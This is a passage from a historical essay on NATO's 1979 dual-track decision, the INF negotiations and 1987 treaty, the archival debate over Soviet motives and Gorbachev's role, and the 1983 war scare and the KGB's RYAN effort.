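The Special Group's report of September 1979 had seemed to imply that even a good arms control agreement could only reduce the 572 planned missiles, not eliminate them. It said that arms control must be "a complement to, not a substitute for" new missiles, and that the need for them "stands on its own".

Yet on 6 November the Dutch representative quoted another passage from the same report, which said NATO might consider suspending its plans if arms control was successful enough. He called this a "zero deployment" option and asked that the joint document mention it. The other ambassadors agreed, provided the wording was balanced, and they seem to have regarded the possibility as theoretical. Social Democrats in the Netherlands and West Germany took it more seriously. According to a West German comparison that Lutsch cites, the public communiqué left out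 or softened some of the strategic reasoning in the secret document. Voters therefore heard more about the SS-20 than about why NATO might need missiles even if the Soviet Union had no SS-20s.

Barton traces the ambiguity to the two arguments for deployment. Schmidt said the problem was an imbalance, which would disappear once the Soviet Union gave up its missiles, while Quinlan believed it was a missing step in NATO's own strategy, which would remain even if there were no SS-20s. But in May 1979 Schmidt privately told a visiting American senator, Joe Biden, that "in the end it will be necessary to acquire some hardware", though not enough for full parity. Two years later, however, the prospect of deploying none suited his party, and his public argument had always allowed for it.

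If the 1979 communiqué had ruled out zero deployment, it might have lost the support of the Dutch and Belgians and weakened Schmidt within his own party. Moscow would also have concluded that no concession could stop the deployment. Promising zero would have made the missiles purely a bargaining chip, contrary to what the High Level Group had said about the need for them. Because the clause was vague, governments that wanted the missiles as insurance could sign the same text as governments that hoped they would never arrive.

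Lutsch attributes the gap to a lack of political will to rule out a zero outcome, and describes complete success in the talks as unlikely but with very large consequences. The allies could tolerate the ambiguity as long as they expected Moscow to refuse, and they had made no plan for a Soviet leader who accepted.

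## From failed talks to deployment to the INF Treaty, 1981 to 1987

NATO's production schedule gave negotiators until late 1983 to reach an agreement. The Soviet Union at first refused even preliminary talks unless the alliance revoked its decision. It dropped this condition in July 1980, and discussions began in Geneva that autumn, according to the short history in the State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*. About half of the time had passed when formal talks opened on 30 November 1981, under a new American president.

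### Was the zero option designed to fail?

On 18 November 1981 Reagan announced the zero option, under which the United States would cancel its new missiles if the Soviet Union dismantled all its SS-20s and the older SS-4s and SS-5s. This was the most lopsided version of the trade NATO had offered in 1979, because it exchanged all of those Soviet missiles for American ones that were still only planned. Critics said Reagan had made the offer so that Moscow would refuse it.

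Geiger's *Controversies Over the Double Zero Option*, based largely on West German diplomatic records, shows that some of the proposal's supporters expected the Soviet Union to refuse it. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger, his aide Richard Perle and other opponents of arms control backed it for that reason. Arms control advocates in the State Department and many West German peace activists feared that it would deadlock the talks.

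But Schmidt and his foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, also lobbied for the idea throughout 1981, partly to calm their own parties. They pressed it on Washington, on hesitant allies and on Brezhnev, who visited Bonn a week before the talks opened. The charge therefore describes the Pentagon's motives better than West Germany's. And a government that makes an offer expecting a refusal may still have to honor it, especially if the offer was public.

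Moscow rejected the zero option and proposed that each side keep 300 missiles and aircraft in or near Europe. British and French forces would count toward NATO's 300, and the plan left no room for new American missiles.

### The walk in the woods

In the summer of 1982 the chief American negotiator, Paul Nitze, went walking in the Jura Mountains with his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, and they worked out a compromise on their own initiative. Each country would have 75 launchers in Europe, the Soviet Union would have another 90 in Asia, and the United States would give up the Pershing II. Because each American launcher held four cruise missiles, the United States would have had 300 warheads in Europe and the Soviet Union 225, though the Soviet warheads would have arrived much faster.

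The formula suited a hedge better than the zero option did. NATO would have kept some missiles that could reach Soviet territory, which Quinlan thought it needed in any case. Moscow would have avoided the Pershing II, which could hit its targets within 15 to 20 minutes of launch. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reportedly liked the idea, and at first Reagan did too. Perle and others in the Pentagon objected to giving up the Pershing II while the Soviet Union kept its own ballistic missiles in Europe, and Reagan sided with them. Moscow also rejected the formula, so it never entered the formal talks. The Soviet refusal suggests that a more modest American opening position would not have been enough to produce an agreement in 1982.

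### The last offers and the vote in Bonn

Schmidt's government fell that autumn, in part because a growing number of his Social Democrats opposed the missiles. His successor, the Christian Democrat Helmut Kohl, firmly supported them. On his first visit to Washington as chancellor, Kohl dropped Schmidt's condition about other hosts and promised to accept the missiles even if every other European host backed out.

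Kohl still had to persuade the public. The Krefeld Appeal, a manifesto issued in November 1980, called on the West German government to withdraw its consent to the missiles, and more than four million people had signed it by 1983. Geiger considers the text one-sided and inspired by communists, but well-known members of the new Green Party also endorsed it. When Kohl and Vice President George Bush attended a ceremony in Krefeld in June 1983, protesters cut off the electricity and attacked their motorcade. Bush afterward advised Reagan to keep "absolutely firm on our schedule" while helping Kohl as much as possible.

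The Kohl government had already asked Washington for a more flexible negotiating position, which would help it answer the protesters. In March 1983 the United States offered to accept any equal number of warheads on each side, from zero to 572, as an interim step. When the Soviet delegation would not name a number, the Americans suggested several between 50 and 450. Some of this flexibility required little sacrifice from NATO. *The Demise of the INF Treaty* (Lunn and Williams 2019) quotes a senior American official as saying that planners had set the original 572 on the high side "for bargaining purposes with the Soviet Union and ourselves".

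In October, Yuri Andropov, who had succeeded Brezhnev, offered to cut the SS-20s in Europe to about 140 launchers with 420 warheads, about as many as the Soviets counted on British and French missiles. On 15 November the United States also proposed a limit of 420 warheads, but as an equal, worldwide ceiling. Andropov's limit applied only to Europe and allowed the United States no missiles. These details come from the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Overview of the INF Negotiations* (1988), an American staff paper that consistently presents Soviet offers in a poor light. According to the same paper, the Soviet Union deployed more than 100 additional SS-20s during the talks.

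On 22 November 1983 the West German parliament debated the missiles in a 23-hour session. Kohl's majority reaffirmed the deployment, arguing that the Geneva talks had produced nothing. The first Pershing IIs arrived a few hours later. On 23 November the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks.

### Deployment without talks

The Soviet Union answered NATO's deployment with what it called countermeasures. It ended a moratorium on building SS-20 bases in the west of the country, moved shorter-range SS-12 missiles into East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and sent missile submarines closer to the American coast. In the year after the walkout, it began work on over ten SS-20 bases, more than in any earlier year. NATO's deployment was also part of the background to the 1983 war scare.

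The United States deployed its missiles slowly and had installed 102 by the end of 1984: 54 Pershing IIs in West Germany, 32 cruise missiles in Britain and 16 in Italy. An accident with a Pershing II at Heilbronn in January 1985 interrupted the West German deployment for some months.

In November 1984 the two governments agreed to negotiate again, and talks opened in Geneva on 12 March 1985. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency credits the allies' steadiness for this. Moscow did drop any demand that the American missiles leave Europe before talks could start. But it also wanted limits on weapons in space, which gave it another reason to return, and it had proposed talks about them in June 1984. The negotiations covered long-range missiles, intermediate-range missiles, and defense and space weapons. According to NTI's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet*,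 the Soviet Union treated them as new negotiations, while Washington saw them as a continuation of the old ones.

### From Geneva to Reykjavik

Mikhail Gorbachev, who had just become Soviet leader, began by proposing a freeze on deployments in Europe, which by American calculations would have preserved a Soviet lead of more than eight to one in warheads. Over the next 18 months his government gave up most of its old conditions. In October 1985 its negotiators said informally that the United States could keep 100 to 120 cruise missiles in Europe for a time if it removed every Pershing II. In September 1986 they proposed an interim limit of 100 warheads per side in Europe and stopped demanding a freeze on British and French forces.

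Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik, Iceland, on 11 and 12 October 1986. They agreed in principle that neither country would keep intermediate-range missiles in Europe and that each could have 100 warheads elsewhere. For the Soviet Union this meant 33 SS-20s in Asia. Gorbachev also accepted on-site inspection in principle, which Soviet leaders had resisted since the test ban talks. But he made the whole package depend on confining American missile defense research to laboratories, and Reagan refused.

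On 28 February 1987, for reasons historians still debate, Gorbachev announced that he would sign a separate agreement on intermediate-range missiles. The Americans had some reason for doubt, because by the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's count this was at least the fourth time Moscow had tied the missiles to other issues or untied them. This time Moscow kept its word, and on 4 March the United States presented a draft treaty.

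### West Germany resists a second zero

The draft left a gap below 1,000 kilometers. Soviet SS-12s and SS-23s, with ranges between 500 and 1,000 kilometers, could hit many of the same targets as the SS-20. The Soviet Union had about 135 such missiles in Europe, and the United States had none deployed there. Washington wanted the right to match them. In April 1987 Soviet leaders told Secretary of State George Shultz that they were willing to eliminate this class as well. Shultz told the allies that if they refused this "double zero", they would have to accept new shorter-range missiles of their own.

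The most likely new missile was a Pershing II with one of its two stages removed. Kohl's government had told voters for years that the Pershing II could not reach Moscow. If engineers could shorten the missile's range so easily, people would suspect that they could also lengthen it. The government ruled out the conversion.

Many of Kohl's Christian Democrats nonetheless opposed the second zero. They argued that NATO needed some missiles in Europe that could strike beyond the battlefield. Without them, the alliance would depend on nuclear weapons with ranges below 500 kilometers, which would explode mainly in East and West Germany. One party slogan was that the shorter the range, the deader the Germans. Defense Minister Manfred Wörner warned Kohl that the agreement could weaken the American commitment to Europe and make the Eastern bloc's larger conventional forces a greater advantage.

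Quinlan had made a similar case in the 1970s. But voters had mostly heard the missiles defended as an answer to the SS-20, and they now saw a chance to get rid of both. Kohl complained to the Belgian prime minister that Washington was repeating the peace movement's old claim that American strategic forces were enough to deter Moscow.

Genscher, who had stayed on as foreign minister in Kohl's coalition, wanted the double zero, and so did the opposition parties. Christian Democrats looked to London and Paris for help against it. Margaret Thatcher disliked the plan, but she faced an election in June, and her government endorsed it in May. The French president, François Mitterrand, would not oppose it either. On 15 May Kohl suddenly called for talks on all weapons with ranges from zero to 1,000 kilometers. Some newspapers reported that he opposed the zero option, others that he wanted a total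 one. Two days later his party lost its absolute majority in the state of Rhineland-Palatinate. His government accepted the double zero on 1 June, and NATO's foreign ministers followed on 12 June, in a communiqué that repeated the West German coalition's wording almost exactly.

Gorbachev agreed on 22 July to eliminate both classes worldwide, including the 33 SS-20s he had wanted to keep in Asia. One dispute remained, over 72 old Pershing IA missiles that West Germany owned but whose warheads the United States held. The Soviet Union wanted them eliminated too, but the United States would not include an ally's weapons in a bilateral treaty. Officially it backed West Germany, but its diplomats in Geneva made clear to the Germans that they would like West Germany to solve the problem. On 26 August Kohl announced, without consulting NATO, that he would dismantle the missiles if the treaty took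 effect. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987.

### What each side offered and held

The 1987 holdings in the following table come from data the two governments exchanged that November, which Richter details in *Implementing the INF-Treaty*. The American holdings in the table are missiles in Europe and exclude spares stored elsewhere.

| Date | Held by the United States | Offered by the United States | Held by the Soviet Union | Offered by the Soviet Union |
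|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1979 | No comparable missiles in Europe, 572 planned | Talks on equal limits | SS-20s in growing numbers, and older missiles | An unspecified cut in the western Soviet Union if NATO deployed nothing |
| November 1983 | First missiles arriving | 420 warheads each, worldwide | Over 100 more SS-20 launchers than in 1981 | About 420 SS-20 warheads in Europe, no American missiles |
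| January 1985 | 102 missiles | The lowest possible equal limits, worldwide | At least 396 SS-20 launchers, with 1,188 warheads | Cuts in Europe if American deployments stopped and British and French forces counted |
| Late 1987 | 429 missiles | None on either side | 470 deployed intermediate-range missiles | None on either side |

The threat to deploy did not bring agreement by the 1983 deadline, and the Soviet force grew after NATO deployed. The American and Soviet governments took four more years to accept roughly what Reagan had proposed in 1981. By November 1987 Belgium had received 20 of its 48 missiles. The Netherlands had a base but no missiles, so the Dutch government never had to host the weapons it had been reluctant to accept in 1979.

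### The terms of the treaty

The INF Treaty banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. It did not cover missiles on ships, submarines or aircraft. The two countries had three years from 1 June 1988 to destroy their missiles and launchers, and neither could produce or flight-test new ones.

By May 1991 the United States had destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846, according to the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001). The American missiles were 443 cruise missiles, 234 Pershing IIs and 169 Pershing IAs, and the Soviet ones included 654 SS-20s. Most of the difference came from the second zero, under which the Soviet Union gave up 957 SS-12s and SS-23s. Crews blew missiles up, burned their fuel or crushed them, and the Soviet Union was allowed to destroy up to 100 by launching them.

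Each country removed and kept the nuclear warheads and guidance systems before destroying the missiles, as the treaty allowed. Franz Josef Strauss, the Bavarian leader who fought the agreement longest, pointed out that it would eliminate only about 3 percent of the world's nuclear weapons.

Verification went well beyond anything in SALT. The parties exchanged lists of every site and missile, which inspectors then checked. Inspectors could also visit listed sites at short notice, up to 20 times a year at first and 10 by the end. Soviet negotiators initially assumed that inspectors would count whatever missiles their hosts showed them, but the final text let inspectors look inside any structure or container at the site large enough to hide a banned missile, stage or launcher.

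A complete ban made verification easier. If each country had kept 100 warheads, inspectors would have had to tell permitted missiles from forbidden ones, and factories could have gone on making the permitted ones. The United States had wanted the right to search undeclared sites where missiles might be hidden. Once the Soviet Union accepted a complete ban, American officials dropped the demand, because Soviet inspectors would have gained the same access to secret facilities and private property in the United States.

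One technical problem remained in October 1987, when Soviet officials disclosed that the first stage of the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty would allow, looked almost the same as that of the SS-20. They proposed stationing American monitors permanently at the gates of the Votkinsk factory that assembled SS-25s, and the United States accepted Soviet monitors at a rocket plant in Magna, Utah. Each team could have up to 30 people. At Votkinsk the Americans could scan every missile canister that left the factory and have eight a year opened. Over 13 years the United States carried out 851 inspections of all kinds, and the Soviet Union and its successor states carried out 540.

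### How the treaty ended

Inspections stopped on 31 May 2001, as the treaty provided, but the ban had no end date. The United States later accused Russia of breaking it with a land-based cruise missile, the 9M729. Russia said the missile complied. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018) reports that Congress, in its defense law for 2019, required the president to state whether Russia was in "material breach". NATO concluded in December 2018 that Russia had fielded the missile in violation of the treaty.

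China also figured in the American debate because it had never joined the treaty and could build the missiles the United States had given up. In February 2019 the United States suspended its participation and gave six months' notice of withdrawal, and Russia suspended its own participation the next day. The American withdrawal took effect on 2 August. Russia then said it would observe a moratorium on deploying such missiles, although by NATO's account it had already deployed one. Russia abandoned the moratorium on 4 August 2025.

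## What the archives say about Soviet motives and the cause of the treaty

The INF Treaty eliminated the Soviet SS-20 missiles that had prompted NATO's dual-track decision, but this does not prove that the decision caused the treaty. In the eight years between the two, the Soviet Union had four leaders, and the last, Mikhail Gorbachev, disagreed with his predecessors about much more than missiles. Whether the hedge worked depends on why Moscow built the SS-20s and why it later agreed to destroy them. Historians know much more about the decision to destroy the missiles than the decision to build them.

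### Why Moscow built the SS-20

Much of the evidence comes from interviews that BDM, a Pentagon contractor, conducted with Soviet officers, analysts and weapons officials around the time the Soviet Union collapsed. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) collects them. General Andrian Danilevich, who directed the writing of the General Staff's secret three-volume work on strategy, described the SS-20 as a modern replacement for the aging SS-4 and SS-5. It was mobile and used solid fuel, and the Americans had nothing like it. He thought the missile made strategic sense because the Soviet Union could now "hold all of Europe hostage".

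Danilevich also said that even a temporary technological lead let a country apply political pressure. Western officials' fear of blackmail therefore had some basis, although he was explaining the arms race in general and described no plan to make demands on Western Europe. He admitted that planners had not foreseen some of the consequences of deploying the missile, and that the Pershing II had made them rethink the decision.

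Another general, Gelii Batenin, connected the SS-20 to plans for conventional war. If NATO attacked, Soviet forces were to counterattack across Europe, covering 500 kilometers in the first five to seven days and eventually reaching the Atlantic coast. Batenin said that strategists could think on this scale "under the roof of the SS-20", because the missile was accurate, hard to destroy and able to reach all of Europe. Arva Floyd, a State Department analyst, had similarly guessed in 1979 that the missile backed up a conventional offensive. But Batenin dated the strategy to the late 1970s, when the Soviet Union was already deploying the SS-20, so planners may have found this use for the missile after others had decided to build it.

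In a third account, strategy played very little role in the SS-20 decision. In an essay in Gassert, Geiger and Wentker's *The INF Treaty of 1987* (2021), Savranskaya and Blanton cite Vitaly Kataev, a senior official in the Communist Party's defense industry department. Kataev said that the defense minister and the party secretaries responsible for defense and arms production decided on the missile among themselves, without expert advice, and that missile designers and factories pushed hard for it. Dmitry Ustinov, who had spent his career managing arms production, became defense minister in 1976, the year deployment began, and one general said that the armed forces had "been taken over by the enemy".

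John Hines, who led the interviews, came to a similar conclusion about Soviet nuclear forces as a whole. In *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (1995), he argues that their growth was "relatively unresponsive to U.S. actions" because it had mainly domestic causes. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) reports that industry officials even resisted missile cuts because workers would lose their jobs. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who commissioned the study, was not entirely convinced that industry had so much power. If Hines is right, NATO's missiles could hardly have influenced the people who built the SS-20, and could only have given a political leader a reason to overrule them.

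These accounts are compatible. Designers could have wanted a new missile and officers to replace an old one, and planners could then have built a strategy around the new one. None of the three men described a plan to start a war, and Danilevich told Hines and colleagues in 1990 that there had been no plan to seize Western Europe. He also said the desire to get ahead of the United States, more than careful analysis, had driven the Soviet nuclear buildup of the mid-1970s.

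All of this is recollection, some of it recorded fifteen years or more after the events. The interviewers sometimes had to question people in front of colleagues, and several early subjects were uneasy about the tape recorder. The archives of the Soviet General Staff remain closed, so historians cannot check these accounts against its papers. It is still unclear whether anyone warned the leadership about NATO's likely reaction, or whether the leaders ever discussed using the SS-20 to put pressure on European governments.

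### The claim about Afghanistan

Some accounts hold that NATO's decision also removed a restraint on the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Soviet leaders had hesitated to invade partly because it would damage détente. In these accounts, they had less détente to protect once new American missiles were on their way to Europe. The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, approved the intervention on 12 December 1979, the same day NATO's ministers voted in Brussels.

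The argument that NATO's decision contributed to the invasion of Afghanistan is plausible but poorly supported. The Politburo's brief resolution does not mention NATO, but it gives no reasons at all. Soviet leaders had urgent worries about Afghanistan itself, because they distrusted its new ruler and feared that the communist government would collapse. They could also see that the SALT II treaty was in trouble in the US Senate. NATO's decision may have left them feeling they had a little less to lose by invading, but the matching dates do not show that they would otherwise have held back.

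### The case that NATO's missiles forced concessions

Gorbachev said repeatedly that the Pershing II frightened him. In his memoirs, which Gassert and colleagues quote, he wrote that the treaty had removed "a pistol held to our head". He used nearly the same image in a 2012 interview with Lifflander and added that the missiles had raised the risk of accidental nuclear war. He also called the missiles "a gun pressed to our temple" in private, while he was preparing for a summit. He had less reason to exaggerate then than in the memoirs and interview, where he was addressing the public and could take credit for removing the danger.

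The Pershing II's short flight time explains much of this fear, because it would have left Soviet leaders very little time to decide whether an attack was real. Soviet officials said the missile would arrive in five to eight minutes, while NATO's experts calculated 15 to 20. West German diplomats eventually realized that Soviet warning systems might need about ten minutes to confirm a launch, which would account for most of the difference.

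Soviet officers shared Gorbachev's view of the missile. Danilevich recalled that Moscow was already compromising when the Americans had deployed only part of their force. Savranskaya and Blanton conclude that the Soviet military supported the treaty because it would remove the weapons they considered most likely to turn a crisis into nuclear war. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, would have had much less to gain from a treaty if NATO had never deployed those weapons.

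But fear of the missiles does not explain the timing. Moscow could have kept the Pershing II out of Europe by accepting the zero option in 1981 or the "walk in the woods" formula in 1982, but it refused both. When the missiles arrived, it walked out of the talks and added more SS-20 bases. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, thought that Reagan's belligerence had the opposite of its intended effect. Western pressure gave Moscow a reason to make a deal, but for several years Soviet leaders responded by hardening their position.

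### The case for Gorbachev and his advisers

In January 1986 Gorbachev publicly proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons in three stages. In the first, the superpowers would eliminate their intermediate-range missiles in Europe and halve their long-range forces. The plan came from the General Staff, where Akhromeyev and a few other officers had begun drafting it in secret in the spring of 1985, just after Gorbachev took office.

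The plan's drafters did not expect Washington to accept it. Like some of the Pentagon officials who had backed the zero option in 1981, they wanted a proposal that would look good and strengthen their negotiating position. If the Americans agreed, the Soviet Union would keep its advantage in conventional forces while the United States gave up the Pershing II. Gorbachev took the plan more seriously. His spokesman and biographer Andrei Grachev, cited in the volume edited by Gassert and colleagues, thought he used it to "trap" his own military into supporting deep cuts. After the announcement, his adviser Anatoly Chernyaev wrote in his diary that Gorbachev seemed to have decided to end the arms race "at all costs". Chernyaev thought the country could not recover without this policy, and that the policy carried no real risk because nobody would attack the Soviet Union even if it disarmed completely.

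Gorbachev's decision in February 1987 to negotiate intermediate-range missiles separately is the clearest case of an adviser changing the outcome. At Reykjavik, the Defense Ministry had accepted eliminating these missiles in Europe only as part of a package that also restricted the Strategic Defense Initiative. On 25 February, Alexander Yakovlev, a close ally of Gorbachev, sent him a memorandum arguing for a separate agreement. Gorbachev's main goal was a treaty halving long-range nuclear forces. Yakovlev argued that to sign it with Reagan, Gorbachev first needed a quick success on intermediate-range missiles, because an American election was approaching and the Republican right was strong. The Politburo approved the change the next day.

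Savranskaya and Blanton add that Soviet fear of the American missile defense program had faded by then, partly because Soviet scientists doubted that it would work. Soviet officials later usually said that they had seen the program's limits early, but admitted that it had worried the leadership. Gorbachev told the Politburo in March 1986 to "stop being afraid" of it, but took almost a year to do so himself.

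Gorbachev went furthest beyond his military's wishes over the SS-23, which Soviet officers called the Oka. The Soviet Union had tested the new missile only to 400 kilometers, so on paper it fell below the treaty's lower limit of 500. Shultz insisted on including it and warned that the United States would otherwise deploy similar missiles in Europe. In April 1987 Gorbachev and his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, agreed, without having invited Akhromeyev to that part of the meeting. He joined only after the concession, but the next day's press coverage made it look as though he had been there throughout.

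Defense Minister Sergei Sokolov called the decision a "state crime". In late May a West German amateur pilot, Mathias Rust, flew a small plane through Soviet air defenses and landed in central Moscow, which gave Gorbachev an excuse to replace Sokolov. The Soviet Union then had to destroy 239 SS-23s.

Shultz's suspicion was reasonable. Papers that Kataev kept, now at the Hoover Institution, show that Soviet officials knew a modified version of the SS-23 could fly up to 600 kilometers. The officials who prepared an October 1987 meeting on the treaty recommended not telling the Americans.

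### Reagan's part

An American president also had to accept the offer. Some historians have argued that Reagan turned from rearmament to negotiation late in 1983, but Granieri argues in *It's Only Easy in Retrospect* that Reagan always regarded the military buildup as a way to reach deep cuts, and that he detested nuclear weapons more than most of his supporters realized. In a 1981 meeting, Secretary of State Alexander Haig wanted to propose "the lowest possible number" of missiles because he thought zero could not be a basis for negotiation. When Haig conceded that zero was the ultimate goal, Weinberger replied that they should say so, and Reagan agreed.

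Documents from 1986 support Granieri. After reading Gorbachev's abolition plan, Reagan wrote in his diary that "we'd be hard put to explain how we could turn it down". Shultz told skeptical officials that the president thought abolition was "a hell of a good idea". A president who shared their skepticism might have treated the whole plan as propaganda. Reagan did not accept the plan, because most allies and much of his own government opposed abolition, but his reply took up the part on intermediate-range missiles.

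Reagan also needed a success after the Iran-Contra affair, a scandal over secret arms sales to Iran whose proceeds went partly to rebels in Nicaragua, hit his administration in late 1986. Granieri thinks the scandal helped create an opening for a treaty that would let Reagan end his presidency well. It probably made him more eager to sign in 1987, but it cannot explain his goal, because he had proposed the zero option five years before the scandal broke and had already discussed it with Gorbachev at Reykjavik.

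The treaty appalled many conservatives. *National Review*, which had supported Reagan for years, ran the words "Reagan's Suicide Pact" on its cover. Nixon and Kissinger wrote in the same issue that removing nuclear weapons without cutting conventional forces was strategic folly. Weinberger endorsed the treaty and took it as proof that strength had worked. The Senate approved the treaty in May 1988 by 93 votes to 5. Reagan's reputation as a hard-liner probably made it easier for Republican senators to vote yes, although public enthusiasm for the treaty would have helped any president.

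### Did the two leaders trust each other?

In *The INF Treaty in Perspective*, Greiner argues that the missiles would have stayed in Europe if Reagan and Gorbachev had not come to trust each other. In his view, the arms race itself produced distrust. Each new weapon made it harder to tell defensive from offensive intentions, and planners on both sides treated even remote dangers as likely. More negotiation would not have broken this pattern, he argues, while each side's leaders still assumed the worst about the other.

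The Soviet position on inspections fits this argument. Moscow had resisted inspections for decades, but in March 1987 it proposed allowing them anywhere and at any time, which was more than the United States would accept on its own territory. Savranskaya and Blanton also link the fading Soviet fear of missile defense to the experience of two summits.

But the argument can easily become circular if historians infer trust from the concessions and then use that trust to explain them. The record also shows a good deal of distrust. At the April 1987 meeting, Gorbachev repeatedly accused the Americans of extracting one concession after another and of not treating his country as a great power. Shultz replied, "I'm weeping for you." Six months later, Soviet officials were recommending silence about the range of the SS-23, and the final treaty allowed inspections of missile sites and factories for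 13 years. The leaders seem to have trusted each other not to attack, while still expecting hard bargaining and possible cheating. This limited trust may have been enough because inspections addressed much of the concern about cheating.

### What if NATO had no missiles, or Moscow no Gorbachev?

All these factors were present in 1987, so the outcome alone cannot show which were necessary. Earlier stages of the dispute allow some comparison because the leaders and the missiles changed at different times.

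| Period | Soviet leader | American missiles of the same class in Europe | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1981 to November 1983 | Brezhnev, then Andropov | Planned | Talks without agreement |
| November 1983 to March 1985 | Andropov, then Chernenko | Arriving | Soviet walkout, more SS-20 bases, later a return to talks |
| March 1985 to December 1987 | Gorbachev | Deployed, with more arriving | Elimination of intermediate-range missiles |
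| April 1987, shorter-range missiles only | Gorbachev | None deployed, some threatened | Soviet agreement to eliminate them |

Gorbachev's decision on shorter-range missiles suggests that he might still have made large concessions to Reagan if NATO had never deployed its missiles. He agreed to destroy more than 900 shorter-range missiles although the United States had none in Europe and Kohl's government would not let it convert Pershing IIs into shorter-range missiles. In December 1988 he also announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops without requiring the West to make matching cuts.

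The comparison is imperfect because giving up the shorter-range missiles helped Gorbachev get a treaty that also removed the Pershing II. Without that gain, he would have been asking his generals to give up the SS-20 for nothing, when they were already angry about losing the SS-23. He might have reduced the SS-20 force later or traded it for cuts in other weapons, but a separate treaty banning the whole class, with inspections, seems unlikely.

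There is better evidence for what would have happened if the missiles had arrived but someone else had succeeded Chernenko, because NATO's missiles were in place for more than a year before Gorbachev took power. In that time the Soviet Union agreed to resume talks but did not offer to eliminate the SS-20. Batenin told Hines and colleagues that by 1987 many officers on the General Staff believed they had everything they needed for their strategy of fast offensives. Gorbachev had a copy of the three volumes that set out the strategy but never read them. A leader closer to the General Staff would probably have insisted on the Reykjavik package, with its limits on missile defense, or offered to reduce Soviet missiles without eliminating them.

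Another Soviet leader would still have faced a weak economy, and some of the more progressive officials and officers already wanted to end the arms race. A limited agreement was therefore possible without Gorbachev. But little evidence supports the claim that Western missiles would have produced the 1987 treaty under any Soviet leader. The most convincing explanation is that Moscow badly wanted NATO's missiles removed, and Gorbachev was willing to concede far more than his predecessors to achieve this.

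### How much one success can prove

Even if NATO's missiles contributed to the treaty, one success is weak evidence of how often such a strategy works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that arming while negotiating leads to agreement either 60 percent or 20 percent of the time, and that the two rates seem equally likely at first. One success in a randomly chosen case would raise the probability of the higher rate from 50 to 75 percent, because 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75.

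But people study the dual-track decision largely because it ended in a treaty. If they looked only at successes, they would find a success whichever view was correct, and the probability would stay at 50 percent. Woolf's objection to crediting treaties to earlier weapons spending rests on the same point. A fair count would also include failures such as the Vienna troop talks.

A single case is better at disproving sweeping claims than proving them. The INF negotiations show that deploying weapons does not always prevent an agreement or bring one quickly. The records can also explain particular decisions, as Yakovlev's memorandum helps explain the decision to seek a separate INF treaty. They cannot show how another government would respond to similar pressure, especially if its leaders had different aims or inspectors could not count its weapons.

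A hedge can be worthwhile even if it does not end in a treaty. The INF Treaty shows that NATO could make a deal once a willing Soviet leader appeared, but the policy also had to be tolerable until then. Whether it was tolerable depends largely on how close the 1983 confrontation came to war.

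## The 1983 war scare as a cost of the arming track

Soviet intelligence officers spent 1983 looking for signs of an American nuclear attack, and in November part of the Soviet air force went on alert around the time of a NATO exercise. Some historians consider this the most dangerous episode since the Cuban missile crisis, while others doubt that Soviet leaders ever expected an attack. If the first group is right, the dual-track decision added to the risk of accidental nuclear war, besides costing money and causing political quarrels.

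### How new missiles could make war more likely

NATO wanted its missiles partly to deter a Soviet attack, but they could also have provoked one if Soviet leaders had feared them enough to strike first.

The first problem was warning time. A missile from the United States took about half an hour to reach the Soviet Union. If Soviet warning systems needed about ten minutes to confirm a launch, Soviet leaders would have had about 20 minutes to respond. They would have had five to ten minutes to respond to a Pershing II if NATO's estimate of its flight time was right, and no time if the Soviet estimate was right.

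Shorter warning time matters most to a government that expects to lose its weapons if it waits. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990, declassified 2015), the fullest official study of the episode, by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, describes a Soviet arsenal that was vulnerable in this way. Soviet missiles in silos could launch within minutes, but bombers needed hours or days to prepare, and most missile submarines were in port. American analysts estimated that after a surprise attack the Soviet Union could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads it needed for its wartime objectives.

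Soviet doctrine also taught that striking first with massed nuclear weapons gave an overwhelming advantage. A CIA paper published by the National Security Archive (2025) concluded that the Pershing II gave Moscow another incentive to strike first once it judged that NATO was about to use nuclear weapons.

A government in this position wants to detect an attack before any missile is launched, so it looks for signs of preparation. But many of those signs also appear during exercises or have innocent causes, so a government that looks hard enough will find some. If it then raises the readiness of its own forces, its rival may notice and do the same, and each can take the other's precautions as proof that it was right to worry.

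The Soviet Union shortened its reaction times. Before 1980 its submarines on duty had to be able to launch within four hours of an order, and by the mid-1980s they could launch within 20 minutes. In January 1983 the Soviet armed forces added a readiness condition for a surprise attack already in progress. Such measures make weapons harder to destroy, but they also leave less time to discover a mistake.

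### RYAN and the search for signs

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a conference of its officers that the new American administration was preparing for war and might strike first. He made watching for signs of such an attack the agency's highest priority. This effort became known as RYAN or VRYAN, from the Russian words for a sudden nuclear missile attack.

According to the advisory board, KGB headquarters estimated that seven to ten days would separate a preliminary NATO decision to attack from the attack. Officers abroad were supposed to spot the decision in that interval. Their instructions covered obvious subjects, such as war plans and the movements of senior officials, but also flows of money and gold on Wall Street and sales of rare paintings. In February 1983 Moscow told its office in London to report every two weeks, even if it had found nothing.

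The London officers who worked on RYAN did not believe that an attack was coming, but they sent what they could find. Moscow had listed blood drives as a sign of war, so they reported a local campaign for blood donors, and headquarters praised the report as especially interesting. In March 1984 the office sent a top-priority cable about a cruise missile exercise, based on a British newspaper report.

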